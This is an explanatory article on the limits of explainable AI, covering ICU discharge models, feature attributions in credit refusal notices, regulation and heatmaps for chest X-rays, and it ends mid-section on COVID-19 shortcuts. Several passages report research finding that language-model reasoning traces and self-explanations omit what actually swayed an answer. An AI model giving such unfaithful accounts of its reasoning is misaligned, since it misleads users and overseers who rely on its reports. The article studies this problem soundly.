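# The limits of explainable AI in high-stakes decisions

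## What an explanation of an AI decision is for, and how it is tested

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. This is difficult because modern models learn how to score a loan application or read an X-ray from past examples, rather than following rules that people wrote. The resulting model may consist of thousands of decision trees or billions of numerical weights, which no one can read as reasons for a decision. People most need explanations in medicine, credit, hiring and law, where a mistake can do serious harm and someone has to answer for it.

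Discharge from intensive care is a decision of this sort. A patient who leaves too early may deteriorate on the ward and die there or need readmission, while one who stays too long occupies a scarce bed and risks hospital-acquired complications. *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* gives a mean intensive care readmission rate of 7%, with a range from 4% to 14%.

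Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, built a model from the records of 17,852 intensive care admissions at the Cleveland Clinic. Every hour it estimates the probability that a patient could leave without returning or dying within 72 hours. One patient was a 61-year-old woman with lung disease, cirrhosis and diabetes, admitted with respiratory failure after a viral infection. At 8 a.m. on her third day, the model put her probability at 28.1%, below the 85% or 90% that the researchers treated as ready for discharge. A chart ranked the inputs by how much each had raised or lowered the estimate. Her estimate was higher because she was not on a ventilator but lower because she was on high-flow nasal oxygen. She moved to an ordinary ward on day six, when the estimate was 96.9%. Wu and colleagues worked from past records, so the model played no part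 in her care, but *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes three Dutch hospitals that use an explainable model of readmission risk in daily practice.

### Four uses of an explanation

If a doctor on the morning round does see the 28.1% and the chart, how are they useful? *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists five purposes of explanations, including winning acceptance for a system and helping everyone involved learn over time. Four uses matter most in high-stakes decisions.

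The model's overall record gives the doctor some help in checking its advice. According to the abstract of Wu and colleagues, patients whom doctors discharged against the model's prediction died or returned within 72 hours 2.32 times as often as patients it had rated ready (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9). The paper is inconsistent about this figure, giving 2.23 in its results and "7 times" in its discussion. But a record over hundreds of patients does not show whether the model is right about her patient, so she needs something she can compare with what she sees at the bedside. If she accepts the system's output when it is wrong, researchers call that over-reliance.

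The hospital's engineers want to find faults in the model or in the data it receives. Wu and colleagues reviewed the charts for 307 patient-days on which the model and doctors disagreed, and attributed 25 to data errors. Some of these involved patients who were on dialysis or blood-pressure drugs at the time of the prediction. Such an error is obvious when a chart lists "no dialysis" for a patient lying next to a dialysis machine. It is harder to spot a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason irrelevant to the task. For instance, if a unit puts its sickest patients in the beds nearest the nurses' station, a model could learn to rely on bed numbers.

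The patient or her family may want to contest the decision. Even a true explanation may do little for contestability, the ability of an affected person to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of their article, imagine a woman whom a bank has refused a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. It does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, but only the second gives her grounds for a complaint.

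Finally, the law may require the hospital or the bank to give an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation under certain circumstances (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). But compliance seems to matter little to the people who work on explanations. Of 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), 8.8% named it as a goal and 58.8% named greater trust. Trust is a doubtful goal on its own, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer also raises trust.

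### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, built one for nearly the same decision as the Cleveland model. It has a separate risk function for each part of the input, and clinicians could inspect these functions one by one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that only models of this type should be used for high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs proof like any other. Their example is attention, the weights that govern how much a language model draws on each word of its input. Researchers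 had believed that these weights directly showed the model's reasons until several experiments cast doubt on the idea.

When the model stays opaque, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output made after the fact. The most popular type among the practitioners in the survey was feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The Cleveland chart is a feature attribution that uses Shapley values, which average an input's added contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. The usual method for estimating them is called SHAP. For images, software draws the scores as coloured regions over the picture, producing a heatmap or saliency map. All such scores describe the model. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*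 cautions clinicians that SHAP values reflect a feature's contribution to the prediction and not a causal link to the patient's outcome. For example, high-flow oxygen lowered the woman's score but did not make her sicker.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is 34. If the model is complicated, either assumption could be wrong, and she can't check them from the explanation.

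Language models can also explain their own answers. A self-explanation is the reasons a model gives a user for its answer, while a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text it writes before the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses probabilities to show why the order matters. When the explanation comes second, the model generates it from the question and the answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. When a trace comes first, the model generates the answer from the question and the trace, so the trace can influence the answer, though it need not, and experiments have found traces that omit what swayed the result. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, question self-explanations in general because a language model produces them by the same process as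 its answers, with no access to information about how that process ran.

### Faithful, plausible and sound

People can mean different things when they call an explanation good. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Reasoning is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, whoever or whatever produced it.

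Suppose the woman's low score came from a shortcut, her bed number. "She is in bed 4" would then be a faithful explanation, but it would convince no doctor and is not a sound reason to keep anyone in intensive care. "Her white cell count is climbing, which suggests a new infection" would convince most doctors, but if the count is steady and the model never used it, the explanation is plausible without being faithful or sound. Now suppose that she had a sedative overnight, that her cirrhosis is slowing its clearance, and that her breathing could still worsen as a result. An explanation based on these facts would be sound but unfaithful, since the score came from the bed number. A relative who had never heard of the effect might well dismiss it as far-fetched, but a specialist might not, because plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues find that most studies measuring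 plausibility leave this out.

The use determines which of these properties someone needs. A doctor who only has to decide about the bed can use the argument about the sedative, because she can check each step herself, however the model arrived at its number. That argument is useless to an engineer looking for the fault, who needs to know about bed 4. Jacovi and Goldberg describe what may be the worst case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. Commercial pressure may make this more likely. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations was pushing developers to make explanations more plausible, which could make them less faithful.

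### How researchers test an explanation

Researchers can check soundness by looking up facts such as the white cell count and following the argument, and they can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) states that no gold standard exists for reasoning traces, because nobody has a true record of the model's underlying reasoning to compare them with. Human judges cannot provide one either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not need it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, mostly of four types.

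**One test is to change the input that the explanation names.** If high-flow oxygen held the woman's score down, replacing it with an ordinary nasal tube in the input should change her 28.1% score. For text, researchers delete the words that the explanation marks as important. Sun describes two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer when the marked words are removed, and sufficiency is how well that confidence holds up when only those words remain. If a model is 90% confident on the full text, 30% without the marked words and 85% with only those words, the explanation does well on both measures. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) applied the same idea to whole concepts. A second language model rewrote questions to change one concept at a time, and a statistical model estimated how much each concept actually affected the answers. On medical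 questions, this revealed explanations that made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers.

The weakness is that an altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so that the output reflects the oddness of the input. Language models may refuse to respond to a damaged text, or they may respond as if nothing were missing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predicted the sentiment of a passage after researchers had removed every word that expressed sentiment.

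A **model randomisation test** replaces the learned weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again. This erases what the model had learned, so a heatmap that looks much the same afterwards cannot have depended on that learning. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for saliency maps in 2018. It can only expose failures, because an explanation that changes with the weights may still describe the model wrongly.

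Researchers can test an explanation by **planting a known cause**, so that they know part of the correct explanation in advance. They add a hint towards one option to a question, or insert a word that flips the prediction, and then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. If the answer changed and the explanation omits the planted cause, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Most claims that reasoning traces are unfaithful rest on this test, according to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). The paper disputes the inference because any readable text is an incomplete account of a large computation, so a trace can leave out the hint and still be faithful in what it does contain. The objection has some force, although for a patient or a loan applicant the omitted cause may be the one that mattered.

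**One test is whether explanations help people predict the model's output.** Researchers give one group the inputs alone and another group the inputs with explanations, then ask both to predict what the model will answer. If the explanations carry information about the model, the second group should do better. But an explanation can reveal the output without describing how the model produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system whose heatmap highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlighted text has nothing to do with the model's decision, but users learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions. A reader who already knew the correct answers could also use the highlighting to predict exactly when the model would be wrong.

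The tests can also give conflicting results. Sun trained language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for reasoning traces and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures, which suggests that the measures capture different things. Years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong. They proposed asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful. In a survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or simply assumed it.

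### A short history

Researchers were working on explanations before the term XAI existed. Martens and colleagues recount that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component, and that by the 1990s researchers were trying to make sense of trained neural networks. The field took its present shape in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on explainable AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left interpretable models as something of an afterthought. The same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Afroogh and colleagues credit it with a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions. Lawyers have argued over how far the text grants such a right, but companies began to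 treat explanation as a compliance issue. Criticism of the field followed within a few years, and some authors now call it "in trouble" or even "dead". Afroogh and colleagues would shift the effort from explaining opaque models to verifying their outputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues want to keep the field and repair its foundations. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve and 11% included a study with users.

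## A loan refusal explained by feature scores

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders that used scorecards, which award points for each item in the file, could easily look up where an applicant had lost the most points. An opaque model has no such list, and one workaround is to compute a feature attribution for each refused application, sort the scores and copy the three or four worst into the refusal notice. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), SHAP, a feature attribution method, is already widely used in credit risk to show why a predicted score rose or fell.

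The notice may be the only account of the decision that the applicant ever receives. If it names the wrong factors, she will dispute those factors or spend two years improving them.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. For a loan, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The software starts with every input hidden, when its best guess is the average output. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the guess. It averages over all possible orders because income, for example, may add little once the software has revealed the applicant's occupation. For an input j among d inputs, the Shapley value is:

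φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in that expected output when j is added. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs there are two orderings, and each counts for half.

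The formula does not specify how to compute v(S). A model that expects 20 inputs cannot run on seven, so the software has to fill in the other 13, usually with values from other applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of these values as often the most consequential in the calculation.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, creates random variations of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results. Variations close to the real file count the most. The weights in the simple model are the explanation. LIME therefore estimates how the model responds to small changes in this applicant's file, while Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and the average score. If her income is far below average but a modest raise would not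 change the model's output, LIME may give income a score near zero while its Shapley value is large.

### Two inputs with the same information

In a simple example, a model predicts risk as f = 2·x1, where a higher number is worse. The data also include x2, an exact copy of x1 that the model ignores. The applicant has a value of 3 on both inputs, and the average for each is 1. Her predicted risk is 6 and the average is 2, so the feature scores must add up to the difference of 4.

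The software can draw a value for a hidden input from all applicants, regardless of the inputs it already knows, or only from applicants who match those inputs. The expected risk under each method is as follows.

| What the software knows | Independent draws | Draws that match the known input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 2 | 2 |
| x1 only | 6 | 6 |
| x2 only | 2 | 6 |
| Both inputs | 6 | 6 |
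| **Scores for x1 and x2** | **4 and 0** | **2 and 2** |

With independent draws, revealing x2 never changes the guess, so x1 is credited with the whole gap in either order. With matching draws, knowing that x2 is 3 also shows that x1 is 3. Whichever input comes first is then credited with the whole gap, and the average over the two orders is 2 each. Sarpong and Commey note that the two procedures agree only when all the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of a credit file.

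Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the scores 4 and 0 follow from two popular requirements: the scores must add up to the gap, and an input that never affects the output, such as x2, must score zero. However, they consider these requirements too restrictive, so the fact that the model doesn't use x2 may not be enough to make 4 and 0 the right scores.

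Scores of 2 and 2 have an advantage when the lender retrains the model. The new model might be 2·x2, which gives every real applicant the same risk as before because the two inputs never differ. Independent draws would now produce 0 and 4, so the stated reason for the refusal would change even though no decision had. Matching draws would still produce 2 and 2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises the problem with a four-line, computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. Here, a faithful ranking must put x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, while a stable ranking must stay the same. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The paper recommends averaging the scores over many retrained models. The averages are more stable, but they no longer describe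 the particular model that refused the loan.

Suppose x1 is the distance to the lender's nearest branch and x2 is the applicant's postcode, coded as a number. With scores of 4 for distance and 0 for postcode, the notice lists only the distance. The lender can truthfully say that its model does not use postcodes, although the model treats every neighbourhood exactly as one based on postcodes would. With scores of 2 and 2, the notice also lists the postcode, which alerts the applicant to the pattern but gives her a reason based on information the model never used. If the model did use the postcode, splitting the credit would halve the postcode's score and might remove it from the notice. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode can stand in for race. An investigator could not tell from either pair of scores whether that had happened, and would have to compare refusal rates between groups.

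### An input that only cancels noise

An input can also get a high score even if it is unrelated to repayment. Suppose that repayment depends on an applicant's savings, which the lender cannot see. The lender sees x1, the account balance on the day of the application, which is her savings plus whatever is left of her last salary payment. It also sees x2, the leftover salary. This depends only on the time of the month and is unrelated to repayment, so it is noise in x1. The best model is x1 − x2, which removes the noise and leaves exactly her savings. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor.

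Suppose the average applicant has a balance of $3,000, of which $1,000 is leftover salary. Our applicant has $4,000, of which $3,000 is leftover salary. Her savings are therefore $1,000, compared with an average of $2,000, and the lender refuses her. With independent draws, her balance scores +1,000 because it is above average, and her leftover salary scores −2,000. The only negative reason the lender can give in the notice is that she has recently been paid. She might reasonably wait and apply later in the month, but by then her balance and leftover salary will have fallen by the same amount, so the model's output will be the same.

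These scores are faithful in that raising x2 alone would lower the output. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that the best possible model has to use suppressors where they exist. They add that testing faithfulness by removing the top-scoring inputs rewards methods for ranking suppressors highly. A model might use race or sex as a suppressor, to cancel their influence on other inputs. An attribution would then give race a large score, and nobody could tell from the score whether the model was discriminating or correcting for discrimination.

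Clark and colleagues also tested whether attributions mainly reflect what a model has learned. They used photographs, because it is easy to add an irrelevant feature to them, and trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 4,800 images of each. Some networks saw a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. A second group saw it on half of each, so it didn't help them tell the animals apart, and a third group never saw it. The networks with the shortcut came to rely on it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on images like their training data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

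The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, to test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was visible, its area received about twice the average importance, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a shortcut or a harmless decoration explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend far more on how strongly something stands out in the input (its salience) than on how informative it is.

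Clark and colleagues used only one type of network and left the attribution methods on their default settings. A loan file also has no obvious counterpart to a bright watermark, so their percentages do not apply to credit. But the study undermines a well-known argument for attributions. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that one method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and many people took this as proof that attributions expose shortcuts. Clark and colleagues got much the same highlighting when the watermark was not a shortcut.

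### Unrealistic applicants, repeated runs and rival methods

Independent draws can also produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old who has been in her job for thirty years. The model's near-arbitrary output for her then goes into the average with the rest. The two-input example doesn't show this problem because its model ignores x2. Many versions of LIME create impossible applicants in the same way. Matching draws avoid the problem but require estimates of how each input depends on every combination of the others, and those estimates may be poor. Developers can also manipulate such explanations, changing the scores drastically while barely changing the model's predictions.

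Chance also affects the scores. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets S, so general-purpose software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of them, and LIME's variations are random by design. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 records from four datasets, none of them about credit decisions. They measured how far down the ranking the inputs stayed clearly apart. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time. On heart disease records, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% of patients, and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for 36%, with ties counting for both. The less important inputs tended to overlap more. If a lender prints four reasons, the top one would probably stay the same in a second run, but the fourth might change.

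Different methods also give different rankings for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because each addresses a slightly different question. They want anyone who publishes scores to state the assumptions behind them, and they supply a ten-item checklist. Stating the assumptions would help an auditor, but a refused applicant would hardly know how to use a detail such as the name of a value function.

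Later work has tried to find which method comes closest to a known answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built artificial datasets with 20 inputs, most of them noise, and measured how much of the total score each method gave to the noise inputs. When the right answer depended on a simple weighted sum, SHAP gave them 16% and LIME 17%. When it depended on inputs in combination, the shares rose to 50% and 63%, not far below the 70% they would have received if the score had been spread evenly over all the inputs. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was promoting his own method, which did better. His benchmark is also open to question. He based it on the formula that generated the data, but his networks had fitted their training examples perfectly, including random errors, so they may have used some of the noise inputs.

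The results were different on real records of 30,000 credit card customers. Katakam averaged each method's scores over all customers, blanked out the top-ranked inputs, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss was nearly the same for all five methods. The methods may therefore give fairly similar accounts of what matters to a model overall, even if they give different explanations of why it refused one person.

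### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An applicant who reads "income" on her notice will want to know whether earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the scores can answer questions like this. Its main theorem, which PNAS published in 2024, concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its function alone.

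The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's own value and that some people in the comparison group lie outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. A model made of decision trees does not strictly fit the theorem because its output changes in steps rather than gradually, but with enough steps it could probably come close.

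Under these assumptions, any rule that relies on the scores alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule is meant to detect models in which a higher income would help. Sensitivity is how often it detects these models, and specificity is how often it correctly rejects the others. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than answering "yes" at random 90% of the time.

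The reason is easiest to see when the model has a single input, income. Completeness then requires the score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. If those outputs are 6 and 2, the score is 4, whether the model's curve is rising or falling at her income. For any curve that rises there, one can draw another that passes through the same point while falling and bends elsewhere to keep the average the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

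This theorem does not show that attribution methods are bound to disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that they are. It also covers only the worst case. The scores might point the right way for a lender's actual model, although the lender could not know this from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average performance too. For a family of very simple curves, they proved that a score's sign is the opposite of the model's real direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well the scores predicted whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP was close to random guessing. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the model at the applicant's position, could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

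Despite the theorem, the scores are reliable if the model is linear, and the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, the lender can rerun the model with $200 more income, then $400, and so on, and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this brute-force approach can outperform many elaborate methods once someone has decided exactly what they want to know. Counterfactual explanations also start from changes to the file.

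### The duty to give reasons in late 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to explain how the duty to give reasons applied to algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it took the position that lenders could not use the complexity or opacity of their technology as an excuse, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the closest item from a checklist of sample reasons, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023). They had to give the actual reason, even if the applicant would be surprised or angry to learn what data had counted against her.

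Neither circular is still in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. In *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), Morgan Lewis counted at least 33 others that were not withdrawn. The withdrawn documents may still carry some weight, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to use them in court.

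The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it outlasted the circulars. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the three main changes described in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not concern the reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to relate only to factors that the lender's system scored. Scores of 2 and 2 would be hard to defend, because x2 played no part in the calculation. But the commentary lets the lender choose how to select the reasons, and the lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just qualified. This choice alone can change the ranking. If applicants who only just qualified had an average of 2.5 on x1, the gap to explain in the earlier example would be 1 instead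 of 4, and another input might well rank higher.

The 2026 amendment affects the postcode case because it ended liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, which is when a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group. Using a neutral input now breaks the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people by a characteristic such as race. Feature scores contain no evidence of that intention. The CFPB has closed all its open investigations that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). Mortgage lenders can still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, as Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. Some states are moving the other way. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has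 enacted a disparate impact standard for credit decisions and that a legal challenge to the federal amendment is still under way.

### Can current methods meet the requirements?

*Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and calls the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". Its argument is narrower than its title and concerns financial systems built on large language models. Most of the evidence does not apply to a conventional credit model with a few dozen inputs.

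They point out that the work of computing exact Shapley values doubles with each additional input. For a language model, each fragment of text counts as an input, so a file of 1,000 fragments would require 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations, which is impossible to compute. But 20 inputs require only about a million combinations, and Regulation B does not require exact Shapley values. They also cite the instability of LIME, which is a good reason to avoid LIME but a weaker argument against SHAP, given what Conti and colleagues found. Their strongest evidence is that language models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. That matters if a lender uses a language model to make the decision or to write up another model's decisions. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* says institutions have begun to try the second use.

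Guo, Wu and Yiu also mention that 72% of UK financial firms use AI and that Americans have over $5 trillion in consumer credit outstanding. Neither figure shows how many lending decisions depend on a language model, and a lender can always choose a model whose reasons it can state. Guo, Wu and Yiu accept a version of this, since one of their two remedies is to restrict deployment to what current methods can explain. Their claim is plausible for language models that make credit decisions, but they have not shown it for credit scoring in general. The problem with ordinary models is that a notice can look compliant while its reasons depend on a choice between scores of 4 and 0 and scores of 2 and 2, which the applicant never hears about.

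The best argument for attributions is that they help developers. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that explanations in general can help to debug opaque systems and uncover faults. Suppose that a lender's training data includes a field that staff fill in only after a customer has missed a payment. The model will do very well in testing but fail on new applicants, for whom the field is always empty. An engineer who averages the scores over thousands of customers will probably find that this field ranks highest, whichever attribution method she uses. She can then delete it, retrain the model and measure the difference. If the field turns out not to be the problem, she has lost an afternoon, but an applicant whose refusal notice gives a false reason can't run this test.

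Clark and colleagues doubt even this use, because an engineer who mistakes a suppressor for a shortcut and removes it will make the model worse. They suggest combining the model with simple statistical tests of each input on its own. In the savings example, leftover salary would show no correlation with repayment, so the engineer would know the model was using it to correct the balance and would leave it in.

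## Chest X-rays explained by heatmaps

A chest X-ray is a grid of up to several million grey pixels, which a classifier turns into one score for each disease it has learned. Nobody could read a separate attribution for every pixel, so the usual explanation is a heatmap, often with red marking the highest attributions. A radiologist can see at a glance whether the red falls on the lungs, but it is harder to know what a high attribution means.

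### How software computes a heatmap

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient. If S is the classifier's score for pneumonia and x(i) is the brightness of pixel i, the heatmap shows the size of ∂S/∂x(i) at each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The software computes all these values in one pass by working backwards through the network from the score to the pixels.

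A bright spot therefore means that the score is sensitive to small changes there, not that the spot raised the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a linear model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, whose gradient is always (w1, w2). A linear X-ray classifier would give every patient the same heatmap, whether sick or healthy.

Several methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients fades the image in from a blank one, adds up each pixel's gradients along the way, and multiplies the total by the pixel's difference from the blank. Expected Gradients does the same with real images in place of the blank. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

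*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser method that is common in medical imaging. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of learned filters. By the last of these layers, the image has shrunk to a small grid, and the network holds many versions of that grid, called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each cell. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

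1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the feature maps A(1), A(2) and so on.
2. Work backwards from S to find how much it would change if each cell of each map rose slightly.
3. Average these values over all the cells of map k to get a single weight, α(k).
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and set anything negative to zero: H = max(0, Σ α(k)·A(k)).
5. Stretch H to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

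Suppose a cell has a value of 3 on a map that responds to haze, with a weight of 0.5, and a value of 2 on a map that responds to sharp edges, with a weight of −0.2. The cell's heat is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The reader sees only the 1.1, so she can't tell that it came from haze. If the weights were −0.5 for haze and 0.2 for sharp edges, the total would be −1.1 and the cell would be blank, because Grad-CAM doesn't display evidence against the disease.

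The colours may also hide how confident the model is. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value is red, so an X-ray that the model gives a 3% chance of pneumonia can have a red patch too. Wrong answers also get heatmaps. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the US, shows them for five X-rays that the model wrongly called abnormal. It also reports that heatmaps from Grad-CAM and a second method occasionally differed in the extent and severity of the highlighted regions.

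### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many reported excellent results. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the training data made the task too easy. In a typical dataset, the negative X-rays came from one American hospital and the positive ones came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, would also distinguish healthy patients from sick ones.

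The original teams had published instructions for training their models but not the trained models, so DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt them. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays from the American hospital with 408 from the online collection. In the second, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over a different period, although the dataset looked safer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain.

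They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive X-ray higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and online images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Relative to the 0.5 expected from guessing, the first model lost about half of its advantage and the second about 60%. Using simpler networks did not eliminate the drop, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second result suggests that the drop did not occur simply because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

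DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with Expected Gradients to find the shortcuts. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, which differed in style between the sources. Others highlighted arrows, the image edges or the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

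The team then trained a second type of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class.

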